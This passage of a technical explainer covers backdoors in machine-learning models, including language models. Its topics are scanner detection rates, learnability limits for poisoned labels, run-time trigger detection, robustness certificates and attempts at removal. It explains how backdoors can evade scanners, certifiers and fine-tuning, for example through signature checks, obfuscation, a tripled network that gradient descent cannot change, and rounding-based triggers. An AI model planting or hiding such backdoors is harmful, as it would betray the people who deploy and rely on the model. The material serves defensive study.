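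The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It detected five of six models with the code backdoor. When it missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the generated text or ranked other strings above it.

The team also ran two earlier scanners on most of the fixed-phrase models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious output, and ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can induce a given malicious behaviour.

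| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The BAIT figures match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, rather than whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so they may not be exactly comparable with the other figures.

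Zero false alarms among 13 models is encouraging, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. When backdoors are rare, even a much lower rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a public library holds 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. Microsoft's scanner provides a candidate trigger with each warning, so a person can check the warning by trying the trigger.

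The detection rate of 36 out of 41 also may not generalize to other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. They differed in the base model, training method and random seed. Half the training examples for this backdoor were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easier to extract. A model trained on a few poisoned examples among millions of clean ones might reveal much less.

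*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation step of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so it isn't a full trial of the scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone are harder to extract than fixed strings.

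Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the malicious behaviour. This is true of the text extraction, but the later steps differed between the two backdoors. For the fixed phrase, they gave most weight to the randomness of the output and then checked whether unrelated questions received the same answer. For the code backdoor, they gave most weight to the attention measurement $A$ and then checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of code with security flaws. An examiner who didn't think to check the code for flaws could have the right trigger and still approve the model.

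Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one defence among several. The scanner requires the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor, including those an owner has added to identify a model.

Other researchers have tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner already knew the malicious action and only had to find what caused it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to train the poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

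Attacks published in 2026 have passed several published scanners, including the three that Choudhary and colleagues tested, whose average advantage was 0.12.

### Why poisoned labels can't hide a cryptographic secret

Scanners may miss a backdoor because nobody has found the right method yet, or because no efficient method exists. Kaneko proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples can't make its trigger cryptographically hard to learn.

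Let $V(x)$ be the attacker's secret rule, which is 1 if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample $S$ of inputs with this rule and runs the training program on it. Let $B$ be 1 if the finished model gives the malicious response and 0 if it doesn't. The trained model then provides a way to predict the rule:

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathbf{Train}(S), x).$$

Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are triggers. Suppose the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. By Kaneko's lemma, the share of inputs on which the prediction is wrong is at most

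$$p\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-p)\,\varepsilon_0.$$

For example, if half the inputs are triggers, 5% of triggers fail, and 1% of other inputs activate the backdoor by mistake, the prediction is wrong at most 3% of the time.

If an attacker installs a backdoor by training on labelled examples, the training program is a learning algorithm for the backdoor's rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run it too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. A secret key doesn't help, because the training program gets information about the key only through the labels.

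The argument assumes that the model's output shows whether the backdoor was triggered. This is easy to see when the backdoor produces a fixed phrase, but not when it produces a loan approval, which a model without a backdoor might also give. The argument also assumes that the attacker's training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work.

### Experiments with poisoned labels

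Kaneko tested the prediction on versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma with between 7 billion and 9 billion parameters. The inputs in the main experiment were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512.

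Another experiment used three attacks from earlier research. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table shows how accurately each side learned to distinguish triggers from other inputs when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
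| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word pattern | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models fitted 82% to 87% of their own training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the rule may not be secure against every algorithm, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training failed for both sides.

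The defender in these experiments received labelled examples of triggers. A bank inspecting a new model normally has none, even if it has access to the weights. It might get some by trying to break the model or by investigating a fraud.

Kaneko also measured how many examples a defender needs when it must find them without the attacker's help. An input triggered the backdoor if it contained every secret string, and the number of strings ranged from one to ten. The defender used Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, to propose likely triggers, and labeled them using the backdoored model's responses. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

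### Why the undetectability theorems still hold

Kaneko's lemma doesn't cover the signature and Fourier backdoors, because neither enters the model through labels.

The results also concern different tasks. The undetectability theorems are about telling whether a model has a backdoor, whereas Kaneko assumes the defender already has labelled triggers and asks whether the defender can learn the rule behind them. With the Fourier backdoor, for example, detecting the backdoor is infeasible if CLWE is hard, but a defender with labelled triggers can learn the rule with a single subtraction.

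### Recognising a trigger as it arrives

A buyer could give up on judging the whole model and examine each input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game. In terms of the loan example, it works as follows:

1. Snoogle chooses a distribution of applications and an honest classifier $f$ from an agreed class of models.
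2. A referee draws a random application $x^*$ from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. Snoogle chooses another classifier $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but may disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all applications.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the bank either $f$ with a random application or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The bank sees the full model and must decide which pair it has.

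A bank with unlimited computing power can detect backdoored applications by learning a replacement model. It labels random applications with the model it received and uses them to predict the answer for the application it is checking. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the model's answer, the bank rejects the application. This works because a rare backdoor seldom affects the random samples, so the predictions reflect the model's ordinary behaviour.

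How rare the backdoor must be depends on the flexibility of the agreed class. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. If this dimension is $d$, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". In the proof's method, each vote uses about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ samples, and the chance of failure is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. With $d$ = 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ = one in a million, that is 1.5%. For a large neural network, $d$ can run into the millions, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be much smaller.

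The trigger's rarity thus helps the defender here, although it makes random testing of the whole model ineffective. The bank doesn't have to find the trigger, because the applicant has already submitted it.

The general method takes too much computation to be practical, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can learn a close approximation to any model in the class from labelled examples.

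Defending against a backdoor doesn't always require learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions that ends at a leaf. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random bits. The chance that an input takes 20 or more questions is at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. If a backdoor affects no more than one input in $2^{40}$, any input that triggers it must take at least 20 questions in either the honest tree or the altered one. Since random inputs rarely take that many in the honest tree, the bank can reject any input that takes 20 or more questions.

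### Where run-time detection fails

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient detector works for every model that a reasonably small Boolean circuit can represent. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a classifier whose answers look random but come from a secret key. The attacker makes a restricted version of the key that gives the correct answer everywhere except at the input $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the correct answer there.

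The attacker then stores the opposite of the correct answer for $x^*$ in the model and obfuscates the model to hide this special case. Because the restricted key reveals nothing about the correct answer, the stored answer looks as plausible as the correct one. Even with the whole model and the triggering input, the bank can't efficiently tell that anything is wrong.

The construction of Christiano and colleagues, like that of Kalavasis and colleagues, starts from an honest model that is already obfuscated. It rules out a universal detector but doesn't show that triggers in ordinary trained networks are impossible to recognise. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though a trained network could be hard to understand without being formally obfuscated.

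The positive results also apply only when the referee picks the trigger at random, whereas Snoogle would choose its own. Christiano and colleagues include this rule because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. The impossibility result holds without the rule, since an attacker free to choose the trigger could still choose it at random.

### What a buyer can conclude from a clean scan

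A clean scan is most informative when the attacker is careless and uses a published method with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. Microsoft's scanner caught most backdoors of this kind in the company's own tests, so a clean result makes such a backdoor less likely. But the scanner must suit the model. A scanner for language models doesn't work on the bank's loan classifier, and the outlier test in Neural Cleanse can't flag a backdoor in a classifier with only two classes.

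The bank should be more cautious about a data poisoner, who may have corrupted the training data without Snoogle's knowledge. A poisoner can't use the labels to build a rule that is easy to install but cryptographically hard to learn. But a scanner may miss the backdoor if the trigger is a topic or style, or if few examples were poisoned. Keeping every application and decision would help the bank, because if an investigation later identifies enough triggered applications, the bank can use them to learn the rule and search for others.

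A malicious trainer controls the weights and the random numbers as well as the data. If Snoogle has planted a Fourier backdoor and the underlying problem is hard at that size, any efficient scanner will pass the model almost exactly as often as it would pass an honestly trained one. The bank would learn practically nothing about that backdoor by running more scanners. If the backdoor uses a signature check instead, an engineer who inspects the inside of the model may recognise the check, but a scanner that has to produce a working trigger would fail to find one.

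## What can a robustness certificate establish?

A buyer can ask for a robustness certificate instead of scanning the model for signs of a backdoor. The certificate is a proof that small changes to an input can't alter the model's answer. A program called a certifier checks for this property. A certifier is sound if it never approves a model or prediction that lacks the property, although it may reject some that have it.

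A sound certificate holds no matter who trained the model, so it protects even against an undetectable backdoor if the trigger is small enough. But for some kinds of model, nobody can obtain such a certificate.

### Why a certifier must reject some robust models

Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and Snoogle has an undetectable backdoor for that method which works on every input. Every input to a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ then has an adversarial example nearby, so a sound certifier $C$ must reject all the backdoored models. If $C$ is also efficient, it could play the examiner in the guessing game, where no efficient examiner has more than a negligible advantage. So for an honest model $h$,

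$$\Pr[C \text{ approves } h] \leq \Pr[C \text{ approves } \tilde{h}] + \text{negligible} = \text{negligible}.$$

The certifier therefore also rejects practically every honest model, even though all of them are robust. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a roadblock to certification. Undetectable backdoors make true certificates unobtainable for the training methods they affect, though they don't make certificates false.

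Letting the certifier make occasional mistakes hardly helps. If it approves one in 1,000 backdoored models, it can approve only about one in 1,000 honestly trained models.

How widely this argument applies depends on the certifier's access to the model. With black-box access, it applies to every training method, as long as the inputs have room for a signature. Submitting inputs alone can't certify a model against changes large enough to hold a signature. With white-box access, the argument applies only to methods that have a white-box undetectable backdoor. The bank loses little with Fourier features, because honestly trained models of that kind aren't robust to changes as large as the key anyway. It loses more with obfuscation, because if a seller obfuscates a truly robust network, no efficient certifier can confirm its robustness by inspecting it.

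Conversely, if an efficient, sound certifier usually approves the models from some training method, that method can't have an undetectable backdoor of this kind, because the certifier would detect it. A seller can therefore choose a method that produces certifiable models. The bank can run the certifier on the delivered weights without trusting Snoogle about the data, the code or the random numbers.

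### Exact verification

An exact verifier takes a model, an input and a maximum size of change. Size is usually measured as either the largest change to any single number in the input or the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all the numbers. Given enough time, the verifier either proves that the model is robust at that input or finds a counterexample, which is an input within the allowed distance that the model classifies differently.

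A ReLU network is hard to verify because there can be so many cases to check. Each unit is either on or off, depending on whether its input is positive. When it is fixed which units are on, the network is a linear formula and the check is easy. But if the allowed changes to the input could switch 30 of the units either way, there are up to $2^{30}$ cases, or about a billion.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An efficient method that worked for every such network would therefore also solve many logic and scheduling problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Edoardo Manino designed one set of test problems in the annual neural network verification competition by turning random logic puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where a counterexample exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

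This result concerns the worst case, but verifiers have become much faster on many ordinary networks. A long-standing test uses 45 small networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first verification attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

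### Bound propagation

A cheaper method calculates the range of values that each unit can take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. Imagine a tiny classifier that takes two numbers and computes

$$u = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2), \qquad v = \max(0,\, x_1-x_2).$$

The classifier approves the application if the score $u - v$ is positive. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the score is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$.

If each input can change by up to 0.1, then $u$ is at least 1.3 and $v$ is at most 0.7. The score is at least 0.6, so the approval is certified.

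If each input can change by 0.3, then $u$ is at least 0.9 and $v$ is at most 1.1. The lower bound is now −0.2, so the certifier can't approve the prediction, even though no allowed change would reverse it. The bound combines the lowest $u$ with the highest $v$, which would require $x_1$ to be 0.7 and 1.3 at the same time.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

- If $x_1 \geq x_2$, the score is $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.4.
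- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $v = 0$ and the score is $u$, which is at least 0.9.

The score is positive in both cases, so the prediction is robust. Leading verifiers work similarly. They keep the bounds as formulas so that shared terms can cancel, and they split into cases only when the bounds are too loose. This method gives an exact answer if the program runs to completion.

A seller can make robustness easier to prove by using certified training, which optimizes the network for tight bounds. A network trained only for accuracy may be robust at many inputs without any practical way to prove it.

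### Lipschitz bounds

A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its outputs never change by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Suppose the network gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest one. According to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the answer can't change within the Euclidean radius

$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

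The $\sqrt{2}$ is needed because the highest score can fall while another rises. If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.2 and $L = 1$, the certified radius is $0.7/1.41 \approx 0.49$.

The simplest way to bound $L$ is to multiply the layers' constants. If each of ten layers can double a change, the bound is 1,024, and the certified radius in the example falls to about 0.0005. Designers therefore usually limit each layer to a constant of 1, which keeps the network's bound at 1. They also have to train the network to produce large gaps between scores, because even with a known $L$, the certified radius is small when the top two scores are nearly equal.

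This method is fast because the bank computes $L$ only once, and each certificate then requires one ordinary run of the model. Researchers have applied Lipschitz certification to models with a billion parameters.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the original model on them, and returns the most common answer.

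Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let $p_A$ be the chance that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ the chance that it gets the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that the smoothed answer can't change within the Euclidean radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then

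$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.$$

The formula follows from how quickly these probabilities can change. Moving the input by a distance $r$ moves every noisy copy by $r$. In the worst case, this lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by $r/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by the same amount. The runner-up's probability therefore cannot equal the top class's until $2r/\sigma$ equals the original gap, which happens at $r = R$.

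The certifier has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. Suppose a two-class model gives the same answer on 1,000 noisy copies. The calculation behind the rule of three shows, with 99.9% confidence, that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.9, which is about 50% larger for a hundred times as many samples.

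Smoothing works with any model, including a malicious one, and needs only black-box access. This is consistent with the certifier argument because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the model Snoogle delivered. For the certificate to cover the bank's decisions, the bank has to make them with the smoothed classifier. Smoothing overrides small planted changes, so it could also repair a backdoored model.

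### One input or the whole model

Most certificates cover one input at a time:

| Method | What a certificate covers | Kind of guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | One input and a stated size of change | Proof or counterexample | May run out of time |
| Bound propagation without splitting | One input and a stated size of change | Proof or no answer | Misses some robust inputs |
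| Lipschitz bound | $L$ covers the whole model, but each input has its own radius | Proof | The seller must design the network for it |
| Randomized smoothing | One input to the smoothed classifier | Holds with a stated confidence | Many runs for each answer |

A verifier can sometimes cover a model's whole input range if the model has only a few inputs. The competition includes control systems with two to six inputs, where the task is to prove a safety property for every state within given limits. A verifier usually cannot cover the whole range for a loan form or photograph with thousands of numbers.

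The bank could certify a sample of past applications and report the share that passed. Like an accuracy test, this gives little information about applications that someone has deliberately altered. A stronger option is to run the certifier on every application as it arrives.

Certification works even if the applicant has already activated a backdoor. Suppose Snoogle's change has size at most $\gamma$ and turns a denial into an approval. The original application is within $\gamma$ of the altered one and gets a different answer, so a sound certifier can't certify the altered one at radius $\gamma$. The bank could send every uncertified application to a human reviewer. The bank would then catch the altered applications knowing only the trigger's maximum size, although the reviewer would also receive many honest applications.

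### How far the methods reach in 2026

Interest in exact verification is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, a program that combines bound propagation with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

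For one set of problems, Kaulen used certified training to produce image classifiers that the report describes as state-of-the-art. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each model, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, and TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

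| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
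| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training a classifier for certified robustness makes it much less accurate. The ResNet-18 that Ngo and colleagues used classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57% for the CNN-7 that Kaulen trained to withstand changes of 8/255. Some of that gap may come from the difference in architecture. But there is also a gap of 26 percentage points between the two ordinary-width CNN-7 models for CIFAR-10, which differ mainly in the size of change they were trained to withstand.

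Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The wide network for changes of 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided. If all of those images were robust and correctly classified, the wide network's certified accuracy would be about 75%, which is higher than the narrow network could reach. Across all six models, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, after spending nearly five weeks of computing time on them.

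The competition used 60 problems from these models, many of them chosen for their difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 55%.

Honestly trained models produce thousands of timeouts, so a timeout isn't evidence of a backdoor, but a backdoor could also cause one. Suppose Snoogle adds a signature check and the allowed changes are large enough to write in a signature. A sound verifier can't certify the model at a given input, because inputs that activate the backdoor exist nearby. It also can't feasibly produce one of them as a counterexample, because that would require forging a signature. The bank would see an undecided result, as it might with an honestly trained model that is hard to verify.

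A network's size alone doesn't prevent verification. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The set is small and some problems involve changes to a single pixel, so this result doesn't show that VGG-16 is robust in general.

The type of network also matters. The competition's designers had to shrink its two Vision Transformers to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. These models are right about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10, while the full-sized model that Choudhary and colleagues attacked was right 97.5% of the time. The test also excluded images for which a standard attack had already found a counterexample.

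A verifier may be more useful for finding faults than for proving robustness when a model wasn't designed to be certifiable. One set of 45 problems uses traffic-sign classifiers, the best of which are right on more than 95% of German signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the problems, and no program proved robustness in any of the 45.

### Which changes the certificate covers

The radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example is a Euclidean distance, so how far each value can move depends on how many values change. Programs usually scale the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture to run from 0 to 1. If only one value changes, it can move by 64% of the full range. If all of them change equally, each can move by only about 3 steps on the original scale of 0 to 255.

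The CIFAR-10 certificates in the table instead cover changes of up to 2 or 8 steps in each colour value. This would stop a backdoor that hides a signature in the last binary digit of each value, which changes the value by only one step. It wouldn't stop the triggers that Choudhary and colleagues used, which could change a value by up to 24 steps.

A backdoor could also work only on the inputs that the certificate doesn't cover. For the first model in the table, the verifier certified 66% of images as both robust and correct, so a backdoor with small triggers could affect up to about a third of images.

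Researchers can also certify robustness to other types of change, such as camera movement, but the changes may be very small. One competition test uses a classifier that recognises indoor objects from a robot's camera, with camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The verifier α,β-CROWN certified 93 of the 100 problems and found counterexamples for six.

With text, even specifying the right set of changes is hard. Another test uses small classifiers that screen questions to a medical chatbot or detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The designers generated rephrasings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the lists for all the rephrasings. A certificate shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It doesn't cover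 a new rephrasing that lands outside, and a counterexample inside may not correspond to any real sentence. α,β-CROWN certified 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

A Lipschitz bound limits how much outputs can change when inputs change, but it sets no minimum. Even a strict bound therefore doesn't rule out collisions between very different inputs, such as the false face matches that the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues makes possible.

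### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong answer for nearby inputs. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but only for test inputs whose correct labels are known. A bank can't exclude them for a new loan application, because it doesn't yet know which decision is right.

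*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a malicious seller could exploit this with smoothing. Smoothing gives the correct answer only if the original model is right about most of the noisy copies. Snoogle could choose an application and make the model give the wrong answer throughout the region that the noise reaches. The majority vote would then return the wrong answer, while the model's overall accuracy would barely change. An attacker who can only poison the training data can also defeat smoothing.

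The formula is the same for honest and corrupted regions. With $\sigma = 0.5$ as before, suppose 99% of the noisy copies get Snoogle's wrong answer and 1% get the right one. The certified radius is then 1.16, nearly twice as large as in the earlier example. The certificate is true, since no change within that radius will alter the smoothed answer.

The same paper describes a seller that supplies a tax authority with a model for detecting fraudulent returns. The seller adds a secret whitelist of people whose returns always pass. Nobody on the list needs to alter their return, so a guarantee about alterations doesn't protect the authority. If the model recognises those people from details that small changes can't disguise, its wrong answers about them could all receive valid certificates.

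A certificate therefore protects against Snoogle's profile-cleaning service if the service makes only small changes, but not against a list of favoured customers. To find the list, the bank would need evidence about the correct decisions for the people on it.

### Certificates that fail in deployment

Most certifiers prove facts about an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the network it runs is slightly different.

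The order of operations can matter too. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1 before it subtracts. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. Graphics processors often divide a sum among many small units, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary from run to run.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can invalidate a robustness proof. They found counterexamples to an exact verifier's robustness certificates for an existing network. They also built networks that made a bound-propagation verifier give wrong results.

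Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid a backdoor in the difference between the ideal network and the running one. A particular number format or order of operations activates this backdoor, rather than a special input. The ideal network is safe, but the same weights can give reversed answers on a computer that uses that arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier then only describes the ideal network more accurately.

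Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for Lipschitz certificates. He tested a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has a computer-checked proof of correctness. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found no test image with a false certificate at the standard radius. He found false certificates only for changes of around two millionths or less.

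He then altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger, as a malicious seller could:

| Images | Test images with a certificate shown to be false | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, because the search could have missed some. Altering the digit classifier only lowered its test accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The certifier couldn't distinguish the altered models from the ordinary ones either, because the ideal networks were practically the same.

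A certifier that is sound only for the ideal network can approve a model whose backdoor works on the bank's computers.

Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs for any input within the certified radius. He then requires the gap between the top scores to cover both the change in the input and the rounding. This check rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false and took milliseconds per input. It also rejected few valid certificates, except on CIFAR-10, where more precise measurements before deployment recovered most of them. It works for networks made of fully connected layers and assumes that the computer follows standard rounding rules. The theory has a computer-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not.

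Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require each program to output a proof of robustness that other software could check. Until then, the bank can reduce the risk by running two verifiers with separate code.

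The organisers also had to specify exact software versions for checking counterexamples, because an input very close to the boundary between two answers can fall on either side depending on the software. Similarly, if the bank certifies its loan model on one system and later moves it to new hardware or a shorter number format, the certificate no longer describes the model that makes the decisions.

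## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A bank that can neither detect a backdoor nor certify its model may still be able to clean the model. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The easiest method to try is training the model a little more. With more effort, the bank can average the model's answers over noisy copies of each input, or compute a clean answer by combining the model's answers to other inputs.

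### Further training

Most training programs use gradient descent. The program measures the loss, which is how far the network's answers are from the desired ones. It then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning means running more of these steps on a finished network. The bank might hope that a few steps on its own applications would disrupt a backdoor and cost much less than full training.

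Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a seller can block this by rewriting any network so that it gives the same answers as before but gradient descent never changes it, whatever loss the bank chooses. The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing a single weight in one copy can affect only that copy's answer, and the other two still form a majority. The final unit checks whether the three answers, each 0 or 1, add up to at least 1.5. Since the copies always agree, the sum is 0 or 3, and a small change to the threshold makes no difference. A small change to any single weight therefore leaves the loss the same, so gradient descent doesn't move any of the weights.

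This network is about three times as large as the original and one layer deeper. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rewriting is hidden. An engineer could see three identical copies, the bank would notice that training had no effect, and keeping only one copy would make the network trainable again. The proof also assumes that each copy outputs only 0 or 1, whereas engineers usually train on a network's scores.

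The signature backdoor usually survives fine-tuning even without this trick. None of the bank's training examples contains a valid signature, so the check returns "invalid" on all of them. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit that is firmly off, a tiny change to a weight inside the check doesn't affect the output. The gradients for those weights are therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

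Retraining the final layer of a Fourier-feature model doesn't remove the backdoor either, because the key flips the sign of every cosine whatever the final weights are. The 2022 paper leaves open whether this backdoor would survive further training of the first layer as well.

Adding random noise to the first layer looks more promising. Suppose the key has length 6.3 and the bank adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every first-layer weight. Adding the key to an input would then shift each phase by an extra random amount, typically about 0.6 of a turn, so the cosines would no longer reverse together. The noise shifts each phase of an ordinary input of length 1 by only about 0.1 of a turn, and the new cosines have a correlation of about 0.8 with the old ones. The bank could retrain the final layer to recover lost accuracy, but if it can do that, it could just as easily draw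 a new first layer itself.

### Fine-tuning and pruning in practice

Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the image classifiers they had backdoored. This reduced the trigger's success rate, but inconsistently across combinations of network and images, and they consider fine-tuning unreliable as the only defence. They could measure how much of the backdoor remained because they had the trigger. A buyer without the trigger, such as a bank, can't tell whether fine-tuning worked on its own model.

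Pruning removes units from the network, typically those with unusual activity. In principle this works well against a crude signature check. The check's last unit gives the same output on every input that the bank can feasibly produce, so the bank could replace it with a constant. This would remove the backdoor without changing any ordinary answer. The bank wouldn't need to know what the unit was for, as long as it did the same to every unit whose output never varied.

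A careful seller can prepare for pruning by building the backdoor's check out of units that also do useful work. In an obfuscated network, the bank would not be able to recognise any unit to remove. Pruning is also of little use against the backdoor that Choudhary and colleagues put in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. That backdoor alters the ten units that score the ten classes, so removing them would destroy the classifier.

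### Averaging over noisy copies

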